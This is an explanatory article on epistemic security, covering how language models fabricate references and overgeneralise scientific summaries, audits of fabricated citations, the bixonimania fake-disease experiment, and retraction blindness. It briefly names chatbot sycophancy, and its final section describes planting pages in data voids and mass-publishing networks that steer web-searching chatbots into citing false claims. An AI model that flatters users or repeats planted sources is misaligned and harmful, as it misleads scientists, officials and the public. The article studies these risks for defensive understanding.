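# Epistemic security and public trust in AI-generated scientific and policy outputs

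## What epistemic security is, and where AI enters science and policy

Epistemic security is a society's ability to protect the processes that produce, distribute and assess reliable information. "Epistemic" means "to do with knowledge", and the processes include scientific research, journalism, government advice and people's everyday decisions about whom to believe. The people who coined and spread the term worried mostly about disinformation, such as campaigns by hostile states, faked videos and rumours in a pandemic. But scientists, officials and their contractors now use AI to find sources, summarise evidence, write papers and draft policy, so errors can enter shared knowledge without anybody meaning harm.

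Most of this AI consists of language models, which are programs that have learned from an enormous quantity of text to predict which words are likely to come next. Further training turns a language model into a chatbot such as ChatGPT, which answers questions and follows instructions. Many current systems can also search the web or run code. A sentence that is very likely to come next can still be false, and plausible but false content of this kind is called a hallucination. Examples include a wrong date, a finding nobody reported, and a reference to an article that does not exist.

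### From crisis planning to AI

The standard definition comes from *Tackling threats to informed decision-making in democratic societies* (Seger, Avin and colleagues, 2020), a report by researchers at Cambridge, the Alan Turing Institute and the British defence ministry's science laboratory. The definition concerns processes rather than any particular set of true beliefs, so a society could be fairly secure and still get many things wrong, as long as its ways of finding and correcting mistakes kept working. *Epistemic security*, a guide from the media development network GFMD, makes the same distinction, using "information integrity" for the quality of content and "epistemic security" for the stability of the system behind it.

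The 2020 report grew out of workshops on hypothetical crises. CSER's *Tackling misinformation during crisis*, the Cambridge centre's own account, lists six, including a global health crisis, an economic collapse and "epistemic babble", in which the population can no longer tell truth from fiction. The same weaknesses kept appearing. False information had become easy to spread, people had little attention to spare, closed communities rejected whatever challenged them, and technology that came between readers and sources made the sources harder to judge. In their summary, Seger and colleagues name two kinds of troublemaker, "adversaries and blunderers", and a scientist who pastes in a false AI summary without reading the papers would be one of the blunderers.

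Seger (2023), in *Should Epistemic Security Be a Priority GCR Cause Area?* (GCR stands for global catastrophic risk), later added the idea of a threshold, the level of epistemic security a society needs to cope with the dangers it faces. Seger argues that this threshold is rising, which would mean that a country can fall behind even if its institutions stay as good as they were.

A discussion paper from the British think tank Demos (2025) called for clearer government responsibility for epistemic security, new regulation and support for domestic news. The larger report followed in January 2026. *Epistemic Security for Crisis Resilience* (Seger, 2026) treats a society's capacity to produce and use trustworthy information as necessary for getting through emergencies. *Why Crisis Resilience Depends on Epistemic Security* (Seger, 2026) describes the method. In September 2025, thirty experts from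 industry, universities and government developed four crisis scenarios and mapped who would act on whom in each. The scenarios were a bank run, a chemical attack falsely blamed on a minority, a legal system obstructed by corrupted digital records, and a foreign power using its control of digital infrastructure as leverage.

In the bank run example, hostile actors wear down confidence in the banks with exaggerated but half-plausible stories. Then small, real thefts come to light, and the same actors present them as proof of a cover-up. People rush to withdraw money, banking apps become overloaded, and one bank's request for Treasury help seems to confirm their fears. Something similar happened on a small scale in 2019, when WhatsApp rumours led customers to withdraw money from Metro Bank, which was solvent.

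From these maps the experts drew seven areas for action, including local news, media literacy, proof of where content comes from, and the ways advanced AI can distort the production of knowledge at scale. An exercise like this can show how a failure might unfold, but not how probable it is. *dinner parties and information ecosystems* (2026), a review of the report in the newsletter distillations/constellations, points out that one scenario from the group's 2018 work was a pandemic with heavy disinformation. That is a striking match with later events, but a single match is weak evidence that the method can forecast. The Demos crises also unfold in hours or days and mostly involve a malicious actor, while errors that AI brings into science and policy may build up for years without anyone intending harm.

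### Why nobody can check most of what they know

People can't check all their ordinary beliefs for themselves, as the philosopher John Hardwig explained in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985). Almost nobody who believes that smoking causes lung cancer, for example, has examined the evidence. With time and training, a person could examine the evidence for any one belief, but not for all of them, because life is too short and some of the evidence takes years of study even to read.

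Hardwig argues that such beliefs are rational when B has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe a claim. B's reasons show that A has carried out the necessary inquiry, but they do not strengthen the case for the claim itself. B can ask a third expert, C, whether A is competent, but this only lengthens the chain of experts, which must end with someone who has the evidence.

Experts are in the same position. Hardwig's example is a physics paper with 99 authors, reporting one of a series of experiments that cost perhaps $10 million. Engineers and physicists spent about 50 person-years on the equipment, and some 50 physicists spent perhaps another 50 person-years collecting data, to isolate and measure 47 events involving short-lived "charmed" particles. Many of the authors would not know how a given number in the paper was produced. Hardwig observes that most footnotes are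 appeals to authority, and that scientists rarely repeat one another's experiments unless the result is important and something looks suspicious.

Hardwig was writing about human experts, and his formula is harder to apply when a language model takes A's place. B's belief was reasonable because A had done the inquiry, but a fluent summary of twenty studies isn't evidence that the model opened any of them. If the model did open them and reported them correctly, B's belief still rests on the evidence of the people who did the research. But B may be unable to distinguish that summary from one with an invented finding, which rests on no one's evidence.

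### The evidence chain

A scientific claim that shapes public life usually passes through five steps: research, publication, synthesis, policy and public belief. At each step, people accept most of the earlier work without checking it. People now use AI at all five steps.

Estimates of how many researchers use AI vary by survey. The publisher Elsevier found that 58% of researchers had used AI tools for work, up from 37% a year earlier, according to *How AI is transforming researchers' daily work*. Wiley, another publisher, surveyed 2,430 researchers in August 2025 and put the figure at 84%, in *AI Adoption Jumps to 84% Among Researchers*. A nationally representative survey of academic scientists, cited in *A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists* (2025), found 65%. These three surveys used different samples and questions, so comparing them doesn't establish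 a trend. HSE University in Moscow surveyed 1,209 Russian scientists in May 2026 and found that 85% used AI in their work, according to CNews' *Масштабы и направления использования ИИ российскими учеными* (2026). In *AI in Science* (2026), a study led by Google researchers, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues surveyed over 600 scientists and found that nearly half used some form of AI every day.

**Research.** Scientists use AI to propose ideas, write code and analyse data. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) studied more than half a million messages from 1,819 scientists on a ChatGPT plan for academics. OpenAI's summary, which has the same title, reports that 68% of them used it to develop research ideas. Researchers and their co-authors are expected to catch any mistakes. On average, the scientists asked the AI to clarify, check or revise its output after about a third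 of requests. They may have checked other answers at the bench or in a library without telling the chatbot. All three authors work for OpenAI or are paid by it, and everyone in the sample had signed up to use the product, so the study is better evidence of what keen users do than of what scientists do in general.

**Publication.** Researchers increasingly post a paper first as a preprint, a manuscript that anyone can read before a journal has assessed it. The journal's editor then sends it out for peer review, in which a few specialists who had no part in the work read the paper and judge whether it is sound, but seldom redo the study. In Elsevier's survey of more than 3,000 researchers, *Researcher of the Future* (2025), 38% used AI to draft papers or reports, and over half of the Russian scientists who use generative AI used it to translate their texts into foreign languages. In *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI*,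 a report for the newspaper China Science Daily, 许 (2026) notes that more than a quarter of the scientists in the OpenAI study used AI to assess manuscripts, though many journals restrict or forbid this in peer review.

**Synthesis.** Researchers combine hundreds of papers into a statement of what the evidence shows, usually in a literature review. They use AI most at this stage. In the Elsevier survey, 61% used it to find and summarise recent research and 51% to carry out literature reviews. Anyone who writes a review is supposed to have read the studies in it. Peer reviewers see the finished text and would have to check the original paper to discover that a summary had distorted a finding.

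**Policy.** Officials, advisers and outside contractors use AI to search for evidence, summarise it and draft documents. Their managers and expert advisers are supposed to check the result, and legislators, journalists and interested outsiders may check it after publication. The surveys above cover researchers and don't measure how many officials work this way. Some of this use came to light only because government documents cited works that do not exist. Official statistics are only beginning, even for research. RAND Europe's *AI in research* describes a national survey of AI in research that the British government's Metascience Unit has commissioned.

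**Public belief.** Most people learn about science from the news, social media, search engines and, increasingly, chatbots. Journalists and fact-checkers check some of this information. The rest is left to the reader, Hardwig's layman, who is the least able to check it.

An error missed early can seem better supported as it spreads, because later readers see a citation where the first reader saw a bare claim. AI speeds up writing claims more readily than testing them. Singh, in *Epistemic Destabilization*, calls the result "epistemic inflation", an oversupply of claims relative to the capacity to verify them. Singh's model is theoretical, but some evidence points the same way. Scientists surveyed by Codreanu and colleagues said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, but also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and a substantial need to verify output. 许 reports that about 45%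 of the 251 scientists who answered questions in the OpenAI study said they spent time afterwards checking or correcting the AI's answers.

### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

In everyday speech, "trust" can mean three different things that don't always occur together. Trust in the strict sense is an attitude, a readiness to take a source's word. Trustworthiness is whether the source deserves that attitude on a given matter. Reliance is acting on an AI output, whatever one believes about it. An official with an hour until a deadline may rely on a summary she doesn't trust, and a citizen may think highly of AI but never act on anything it produces.

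Philosophers have mostly asked when trust can yield knowledge. *Believing on Trust* (Kappel, 2014), for instance, tries to show how a belief held on trust, in the sense Hardwig's cases require, can be justified and count as knowledge. Hardwig allowed a layman to refuse to defer to an expert on a few grounds: the expert has an interest in the outcome, is lying, or is covering for colleagues. Hardwig thought these faults matter less among experts, because peers can test the argument and will detect them.

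A language model has no colleagues to protect, but the company selling it does have an interest. A better basis for trusting a model is probably how often similar systems have been right on similar tasks, much as people trust a thermometer because of its record. The record has to be for the task at hand, because a model that writes excellent code may still misdescribe a clinical trial. Trust calibration means matching how much one relies on a source for each task to how reliable it is at that task, so neither more trust nor more suspicion is an improvement in itself.

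### How AI could weaken or improve collective knowledge

The broadest survey of the dangers is *AI Epistemic Risks* (Yang, Casper and colleagues, June 2026), whose thirty authors include Seger. It lists three mechanisms by which AI could make a whole society worse at forming accurate beliefs.

The first mechanism is persuasion and manipulation. It can be deliberate, as when a government or a fraudster uses AI to change minds, or accidental, as with sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with its user. The second is cognitive offloading, or handing mental work to a tool. People have long done this with notebooks and calculators, but Yang and colleagues think AI differs in kind and may lead to cognitive decline. The third is a feedback loop in which people learn from AI output, AI systems learn from what people then write, and the range of ideas available to both narrows. The paper argues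 that this is already making ideas more alike and may in time split societies into separate camps. It also argues that the three mechanisms probably strengthen one another.

Offloading may matter most for the evidence chain, because every step depends on somebody who is still able to check. Until recently the evidence for it was largely correlational, and people who think less carefully may simply use AI more. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports a series of randomised trials in which AI help left people less persistent and worse at working alone afterwards. Because the trials were randomised, they can show that AI caused the drop. They don't settle whether years of use wear down a trained scientist's judgement, which will take longer to answer. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) raises the further concern that if an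 assistant acts unprompted and solves problems before its user has put them into words, the user may lose the habit of noticing what they don't know. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that nobody has yet established whether making chatbots seem human adds to lasting offloading.

Yang and colleagues also write that AI could be an "unprecedented lever" for improving how societies reason, though not by default, and they look to changes in system design, institutions and incentives. *AI for epistemics* describes tools that might be part of this, which would trace where a claim came from, track which evidence and reasoning it depends on, and gather the best arguments for and against it. Such tools would directly address Hardwig's problem, since a reader could take minutes instead of weeks to follow a chain back to someone with evidence. But the essay also suggests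 that most of the work may be in getting more people to want an accurate answer more often.

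## Fabricated references and distorted summaries: how they arise and how common they are

A reference lets readers trace a claim to its evidence, but language models can get references wrong in three ways. They may cite a work that does not exist, which is a fabricated reference. They may cite a real work that does not support the claim, such as a study of mice as evidence about patients. Or they may cite a real and relevant work but summarize it too broadly, turning a trial in 80 hospital patients into a general statement about what a drug does.

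A database search can quickly expose most fabricated references, but someone has to read the source to find the other two errors. Nearly all the available counts are therefore of fabrication, which is probably not the most common error. In Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, calls AI citations that are inaccurate, biased or incomplete the "bigger and more important problem".

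### How a model invents a reference

When a researcher asks a chatbot without web access for papers on a topic, the model has no list of papers to consult. It has learned from training which words occur in titles on the topic, which surnames appear near them, which journals publish such work, and what a DOI (the permanent code that identifies an article) looks like. It writes a reference the way it writes any other sentence, one likely word after another, so it produces a title that is likely given the author and a journal that is likely given the title.

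A language model writes a reference by predicting a likely continuation of the text. The likeliest continuation is correct for a famous paper, because its details appeared so often in the training text, but it may be a blend of several real papers if the paper is obscure. No step in the process checks the finished reference against a catalogue, and false references are formatted as neatly as correct ones, so the researcher gets no warning.

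Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, had nine models produce 108,000 references from memory on 50 computer science topics, then checked them against a bibliographic database and the web. When asked for 15 references, no model got the authors right more than 14% of the time. Titles were more accurate, but even the best model got only 40% right. The first two references in a list were much more accurate than the rest, as one would expect if the models listed the well-known papers first. Chen and colleagues also trained simple detectors on one model's internal activity. A detector that could identify wrong authors was close to useless at identifying wrong titles, which suggests that the parts of a reference can go wrong separately.

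These were fairly small open models working without search, so the percentages are a poor guide to current commercial chatbots. But the same kind of half-true reference also appears in published papers. In *Testing Our Foundations*, a paper for a February 2027 conference, Denny, Barbre and colleagues confirmed 30 fabricated references in computing education papers. Thirteen appeared to be entirely invented. The other 17 had real titles but false authors, and sometimes other false details. One of these credited a real paper on AI code generation to three prominent researchers in the field who had no part in it.

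### Why search tools help, and where they fall short

Specialised academic search tools such as Consensus, Undermind and Elicit rarely invent references, because the model doesn't write them. Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, describes a typical design in which the tool searches an index of papers and labels each result. The model drafts an answer and tags its claims with those labels. An ordinary computer program then checks that every tag matches a retrieved paper and fills in the bibliographic details. If a tag matches nothing, the model has to try again.

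Tay tested 100 references from Consensus and Undermind. A checking service matched 93 with high confidence, some with small errors such as a wrong year, and the other seven were real works with faulty records. None of the 100 was fabricated, but the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, and Tay calls the test informal. An earlier comparison from 2024 also found essentially no fabricated references from Elicit and SciSpace.

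This protection depends on having a fixed collection of papers to check against. *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* (Tay, 2025) points out that general chatbots that search the open web can't easily do the same. A chatbot may also answer from memory without searching, and the index itself may list works that don't exist. Even when the check works, it confirms only that the tool retrieved the paper, and the model may still have misread it. A search tool can therefore remove fabricated references from a review but leave false claims attributed to real papers.

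### Summaries that claim more than the study found

The main evidence on overbroad summaries comes from Peters and Chin-Yee's *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025). They compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts, looking for conclusions broader than the originals supported. Most of the models overgeneralised even when instructed to be accurate. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B did so in 26% to 73% of cases.

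This error is easy to miss because every word of the summary may have a basis in the paper. The summary omits qualifications, such as the age of the patients, the size of the sample, or the past tense that limits a result to the people studied. An official reading the summary has no reason to suspect that anything is missing.

Newer models tended to do worse than older ones, so better general ability alone doesn't seem to fix the problem. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest testing models specifically for this fault and lowering the "temperature", a setting that controls how random the output is. All the models they name are out of date, and nobody seems to have published a repeat of the test on 2026 models, so the current rate is unknown.

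### An audit of 111 million references

There is much more evidence on fabricated references. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from three preprint archives and PubMed Central, a library of biomedical journal articles.

They searched for each title in two large databases, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. For titles that didn't match, they used a language model to remove references to things like news articles and correct badly extracted titles, then searched again. They looked for any remaining titles in Google Scholar. Some real references still went unmatched because databases have gaps and software misreads reference lists, so a raw count of unmatched references would overstate how many were fabricated.

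Zhao and colleagues dealt with this by subtraction. ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, so they treated the unmatched rate in that month as the ordinary error rate and counted only the excess over it. If 3 references in 1,000 were untraceable in November 2022 and 7 in 1,000 in a later month, for example, the estimate for the later month would be 4 in 1,000. Their regression also allows for changes in which journals and conferences people cite, since some are harder to trace than others. The estimated number of fabricated references in month *t* is then

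N(t) = R(t) × ε(t)

where R(t) is the number of references that month and ε(t) is the excess rate. The table gives the results for August 2025, the last month of data.

| Archive | Main fields | Papers checked | Estimated share of references fabricated | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Physics, mathematics, computing | 1,465,145 | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | Biology | 261,928 | 0.21% | 478 |
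| SSRN | Social sciences, law | 421,698 | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | Biomedicine | 374,807 | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The subtraction assumes that ordinary errors would have stayed at their 2022 level. If databases had become slower to list new papers, for example, the method would count the extra unmatched references as fabrications. To test this, students searched by hand, without AI tools, for 100 unmatched references from each archive. *Supplementary Information for LLM hallucinations in the wild* reports that the share that didn't exist agreed with the statistical estimate in all four archives, within the margin of error. Samples of 100 leave a margin of about ten percentage points either way, so the check can rule out only large errors in the estimate.

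The headline estimate of 146,932 fabricated references in 2025 is partly a forecast. Zhao and colleagues fitted an exponential curve to the monthly counts and used it to fill in September to December. Nearly two-thirds of the August total comes from PubMed Central, where they examined only a tenth of the papers. The estimate is therefore better stated as "roughly 150,000". The total for all of science is probably higher, because the estimate covers only four archives and leaves out references that pair a real title with false authors.

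Most of these references are spread thinly across many papers. On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to a tenth of the references were unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half were unmatched rose by only 0.1 points. This pattern suggests many authors accepting a few bad suggestions more than a few people submitting entirely AI-generated papers. Fabrication was also more common in arXiv subfields where abstracts showed more signs of AI writing, with a correlation of 0.44. This supports the view that AI is the main cause of the rise, though it can't show where any particular reference came from.

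### Who cites the missing papers, and who gets the credit

People who cite fabricated work tend to be newcomers. Zhao and colleagues compared the last authors on affected papers with those on similar papers from the same month and field. Before 2023, those on the affected papers had published 62% fewer papers in the arXiv group, 63% fewer in bioRxiv, 73% fewer in SSRN and 27% fewer in PubMed Central. Small teams and solo authors also had higher rates of fabricated references. Someone who knows a field well is more likely to notice an unfamiliar reference, and a co-author might also check it.

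By 2025 the same authors were publishing nearly as much as the comparison group. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI has let inexperienced or careless researchers produce more. That may be right, but newcomers' output usually grows anyway, so the narrowing gap alone is weak evidence for it.

Fabricated references tend to credit researchers who are already prominent. The authors named in fabricated references were 22% less likely than those in real ones to match any actual researcher. When a name did match, the researcher had on average 69% more publications and 58% more citations than the authors in comparable real references, and was somewhat more likely to have a male name. This fits the way models compose references, since a name that appears often in the training text is more likely to be generated.

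The real references in the affected papers also leaned towards prominent authors. If AI suggested many of these, it may be shifting scientific credit on a far larger scale than the fabricated references alone indicate, and checking whether cited papers exist would not detect it.

### The Lancet audit

Topaz, Roguin and colleagues (2026) published their audit of biomedical papers as a letter in *The Lancet*, which beSpacific's *Fabricated citations* reproduces at length. They took almost 2.5 million PubMed Central papers published between January 2023 and mid-February 2026 and, of the 125.6 million references in them, kept only the 97.1 million with a PubMed ID, the number PubMed gives each article it lists.

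For each of these, software looked up the ID and compared the article with that ID to the printed reference. Filters, including a language model, removed harmless differences such as shortened titles. The team then searched for the remaining works in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. They classed works found in none of the four as fabricated, and works that existed under another ID as ordinary reference errors.

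CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) reports 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. About one paper in 2,828 contained at least one in 2023, compared with one in 458 two years later. For early 2026, up to mid-February, the figure was one in 277. It also reports that the rate was 57% higher in review articles, which guideline writers rely on, than in other papers. In one paper on urinary surgery, 18 of 30 references were fabricated, each fitted to the narrow topic and attributed to real urologists.

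Three reviewers checked a sample of 500 entries and put the system's precision, the share of flagged references that really were fabricated, at 91%. At that rate, about 360 of the 4,046 flagged references would be false alarms. The test didn't measure recall, the share of all fabricated references that the system caught. Ella Flemyng of Cochrane, which produces systematic reviews of medical evidence, told Retraction Watch that the letter gave too few details of its methods.

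### Why the two audits differ

Two studies of PubMed Central produced very different estimates of how common fabricated references are. Topaz and colleagues found 56.9 per 10,000 papers in early 2026, or roughly 0.015% of references, given about 39 checked references per paper. Zhao and colleagues estimated 0.27% for August 2025, about eighteen times as much, even though the rate should have been lower at that earlier date.

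The most likely explanation is that the audit checked only references with PubMed IDs. A paper that doesn't exist has no ID, so Topaz and colleagues could catch a fabricated reference only if it carried another article's ID. A reader commenting on the Retraction Watch story suspected that publishers' or PubMed Central's matching software had attached many of these IDs by mistake. Nobody has confirmed this, but it would explain how invented papers came to have IDs. Most fabricated references would then be among the 23% that the audit left out, along with websites and books.

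This could account for the whole gap. About 1.1% of the excluded references would have to be fabricated for the overall rate to reach 0.27%. That is a high rate, but one would expect to find fabricated references in this group.

The two teams also treated Google Scholar differently. It lists some works only because another paper has cited them, so a fabricated reference can acquire an entry. Zhao and colleagues accepted such an entry as proof that the work existed only if at least three papers had cited it. Topaz and colleagues counted a reference as fabricated only if they found it in no database, so a single entry may have been enough to keep a fabricated reference out of their count. Their filters may have excluded other fabricated references too.

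Some of the difference could also arise if Zhao and colleagues counted ordinary errors that had become more common since 2022 as fabrications. Given the hand check, this probably explains at most a small part of the eighteenfold gap. The true share of fabricated references in PubMed Central is probably much closer to 0.27% than to the Lancet estimate. The Lancet figures are better read as minimums, so "one paper in 277" means at least one in 277. In both audits, the steepest rise in fabricated references begins in mid-2024.

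Topaz and colleagues attribute that date to the months a paper spends at a journal before publication. But the preprint archives show the same delay, even though preprints appear soon after submission. Zhao and colleagues suggest instead that the rise followed the arrival of AI search and research assistants, which gather citations automatically from the web. If so, early versions of these tools may have spread the problem by encouraging people to let AI handle their references.

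### Counts from conferences

Computer science conferences publish their papers openly, so researchers can check suspicious references one by one. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, examined 17,842 papers from ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, three leading conferences in computational linguistics. Software flagged 2,950 papers with references it couldn't match. After checking these by hand, the researchers confirmed at least one fabricated reference in 20 papers from 2024 and 275 from 2025, a rise from 0.28% of papers to 2.59%. The rate at EMNLP in late 2025 was 3.7%. They looked only at references that mentioned arXiv or the field's own conferences, so these too are minimum figures.

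Rates at other conferences depend heavily on the definition. Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026), in *Phantom References*, report that about one in twenty papers at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, and USENIX Security in 2025 contained at least two references that were probably fabricated. They counted real works with substantially wrong author lists as fabricated, which Zhao and colleagues would have accepted. GhostCite, another 2026 audit of AI and security conferences, found invalid references in 1.07% of papers, but that average covers 2020 to 2025, including years before ChatGPT existed. In computing education, Denny and colleagues confirmed three fabricated references at one conference in 2025 and 17 in 2026.

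### How much of this is new?

Citation errors are much older than chatbots. Systematic reviews have found mistakes in about one in four references in medical journals, as CIDRAP notes, and people also cited non-existent works before language models could generate them. Tay describes one such "ghost reference" with 43 citations in Google Scholar. Authors copy references from one another and from databases without opening the papers themselves. Sakai and colleagues traced one wrong arXiv number through hundreds of later citations, and argue that a fabricated reference does not prove that the person citing it used AI.

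Most references that look suspicious turn out not to be fabricated. Sakai and colleagues found no fabrication they could confirm in nine in ten of the papers their software flagged. Denny and colleagues examined 828 references whose authors didn't seem to match. The largest group, 229, were correct in the paper and wrong only in the publisher's database. Some fabrications may come from paper mills, businesses that sell fraudulent manuscripts, although the mills can use chatbots too.

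All this is a good reason not to accuse an individual over one bad reference, but it does much less to explain the rise. Zhao and colleagues had already subtracted the old error rate, and careless copying, an old habit, wouldn't suddenly increase tenfold in a year at the linguistics conferences. Denny and colleagues searched papers from 2021 onwards and found references they could confirm as fabricated only in those from 2025 and 2026. Most of the older errors were also milder, such as a wrong year or a missing author, and readers could still find the source.

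The rise may be slowing. In the Lancet audit, the rate increased by 11%, from 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers in the last quarter of 2025 to 56.9 in early 2026, after a more than twelvefold rise since 2023. But the early 2026 figure covers only seven weeks, and many of those papers were written months earlier. Zhao and colleagues saw no levelling off in any of their archives before their data ended. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) reports that final checks at ACL 2026, a computational linguistics conference, still found citations to non-existent works in more than 100 accepted papers.

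Software that copies references from an index should help, since it gives authors fewer chances to paste in an invented one. But none of these audits recorded which tools authors used, so they can't show whether fields that have adopted such software are improving faster.

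## How false claims circulate between AI systems and the published record

Language models learn from published text and help people write more of it, so an error can pass back and forth between models and published text. Someone posts a false text online, a model repeats its claim, and users pass on the model's answer. A researcher then cites the false text in a paper. Readers and chatbots that search for the claim now find it cited there, which makes it look established. A fabricated reference can spread the same way without anyone planting it.

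A model may absorb a text during training, months before release, or a chatbot may retrieve the text by searching the web while it answers. When a model absorbs a text, the text's claims are mixed in with everything else the model has learned. Deleting a false page usually stops retrieval, but a model that has absorbed the page keeps what it learned until the developer retrains or replaces it.

### The bixonimania experiment

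In March 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented a disease called bixonimania to show how text from the web ends up in chatbot answers. It supposedly turned eyelids pink after too much blue light from screens. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* recounts that the team published two blog posts and then two preprints. The lead author, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic (roughly "lying loser"), did not exist.

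The first preprint, *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (2024), appeared on 26 April. It describes software that detects the disease from photographs with 92% accuracy, but also includes the words "this entire paper is made up". It thanks a professor at the Starfleet Academy and credits its funding to the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation, for work in "advanced trickery".

The second, *Bixonimania* (2024), followed on 6 May and reports a randomised trial on "made-up individuals". Some have skin types Q and Z, although the scale runs from I to VI. The abstract describes fifty participants split between two groups, but a table lists fifty in each. Both preprints also give the wavelength of blue light as 500 to 700 nanometres, a range that is mostly green to red.

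Anyone who read either paper in full would have realized it was a joke. But the first preprint's abstract doesn't disclose this. It reads like that of any minor dermatology paper and reports that the disease affects about 1 person in 90,000. An author who read only the abstract, or a model that received only the abstract from a search tool, would have missed the plainest warnings.

*Scientifically Speaking* (Hindustan Times) lists the chatbots' answers from 2024 and one from May 2026. *The truth behind a medical condition that never existed* (Straight Arrow News) and *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI* (Tangermann) cover the others.

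| Chatbot | Answers in 2024 | Answers in March 2026 | Answers in April and May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Copilot | An "intriguing and relatively rare condition" | None reported | None reported |
| Google Gemini | Caused by too much blue light; see an ophthalmologist | None reported | Not a real disease |
| Perplexity | Affects 1 person in 90,000 | An emerging disease | None reported |
| ChatGPT | A possible explanation for users' symptoms | Probably made up; a few days later, real | Not a real disease (April); not a standard medical term (May) |
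| Claude | None reported | None reported | Not a real disease |

Some of the 2024 answers came after people asked about bixonimania by name, and others came after people described symptoms. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström says that the name came up only late in a conversation, once she had ruled out conjunctivitis, allergies and other common causes. So a patient who typed "sore eyes" would probably not have received the fake diagnosis straight away.

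The dates suggest that Copilot, at least, found the false claims through web search, although most accounts of the experiment describe it as contamination of training data. To Vima's *Πάσχετε από bixonimania;* (2026) dates Copilot's answer to 13 April 2024, about four weeks after the first blog post and almost two weeks before the first preprint appeared. Developers don't normally train and release a new model in four weeks. The blog posts alone were probably enough to produce the answer, and Osmanovic Thunström herself was surprised that chatbots had picked them up.

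### From preprint to journal and back

The fake disease bixonimania entered a peer-reviewed journal, *Cureus*, in November 2024. *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024) reports on 250 patients in India with dark circles around the eyes. Patients with worse darkening reported more screen time, averaging 3.1 hours in mild cases and 6.6 in severe ones. The discussion describes bixonimania as an "emerging form" of the condition, linked to blue light, and says research on the mechanism is under way, so a fictional disease appeared to support what may have been a real correlation.

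It is not known whether the authors found the preprint through a chatbot or an ordinary search for papers on blue light and eyelids. This step of the circle therefore shows that authors and reviewers missed a fake source, but not necessarily that AI led them to it. Osmanovic Thunström told Scientific American that the journal's citation then made the disease look more real to chatbots. That is plausible, since search systems tend to favour journals, but nobody seems to have compared chatbots' answers before and after the article came out.

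*Cureus* retracted the article on 30 March 2026, sixteen months after publication and only after *Nature* contacted the journal for a news feature. The retraction notice, which Tangermann quotes, mentions "three irrelevant references, including one reference to a fictitious disease". The editors also said they no longer had confidence in the accuracy or provenance of the work.

The chatbots' better answers in April and May are hard to interpret. OpenAI told *Nature* that its technology had become better at giving accurate medical information. But after *Nature* published its feature on 7 April, any person or chatbot searching for the disease would find articles exposing it as fake. The later answers show that a well-publicised correction reaches chatbots quickly, but they are little evidence of how the same chatbots would handle a fake that no journalist had exposed.

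### Papers that stay in circulation after retraction

A retraction may not stop a false claim from circulating, because the journal can mark only its own copy of the paper. Press reports, other copies and later articles go on repeating the claim. A model's training data may therefore contain the finding hundreds of times and the retraction notice once.

In *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?*, Thelwall and colleagues (2025) asked a small ChatGPT model, 4o-mini, to judge the quality of 217 well-publicised papers, 30 times each. Journals had retracted these papers, or they had other serious problems. None of the 6,510 replies mentioned a retraction or the relevant errors, and 190 of the papers received fairly high marks. The researchers also took 61 claims from the retracted papers and asked ten times whether each was true. About two-thirds of the replies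 were positive.

That isn't an error rate, because a retracted paper can contain true statements, and journals retract some papers for plagiarism or missing ethical approval. The model is also long out of date. Its failure to mention retractions is more worrying, since an official would want to know that a paper had been retracted, whatever the reason. Search tools could fix much of this by checking each paper against the public list of retractions before citing it, but a model that answers from memory doesn't do this.

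### Planted sources and empty corners of the web

Osmanovic Thunström filled her papers with jokes and consulted doctors and patients to limit the harm. A company selling a supplement, or a government trying to spread a story, would do neither. A planted source is a false document put online so that AI systems will learn from it or retrieve it. It works best in a "data void", a topic with little reliable material, because a chatbot searching for information on that topic may find nothing else.

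In *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) ran something close to a controlled version of the bixonimania experiment. They identified 56 data-void topics, published one page on each, and questioned ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro. The planted page appeared in 31% of the answers, nearly always as a cited source. Only 26.8% of the answers that cited or used the page included a warning about it. Wording the question sceptically helped slightly, and the choice of chatbot made no large difference.

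The 31% doesn't apply to ordinary questions, because the questions all contained the unusual terms that a target of the manipulation would have heard beforehand. Someone who asks which supplements are safe for children is much less exposed than someone who asks about one obscure brand. But scientists and policy advisers often ask about obscure subjects, such as new chemicals, rare diseases and minor regulations, on which little has been published.

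Some manipulators seem to rely on volume. The Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites with few human readers, published millions of articles in 2024, and several analysts concluded that it was targeting AI crawlers, the programs that collect web pages for AI companies. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported in March 2025 that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in about a third of answers. A smaller academic test by Alyukov and colleagues the same year found disinformation in only about 5% of answers.

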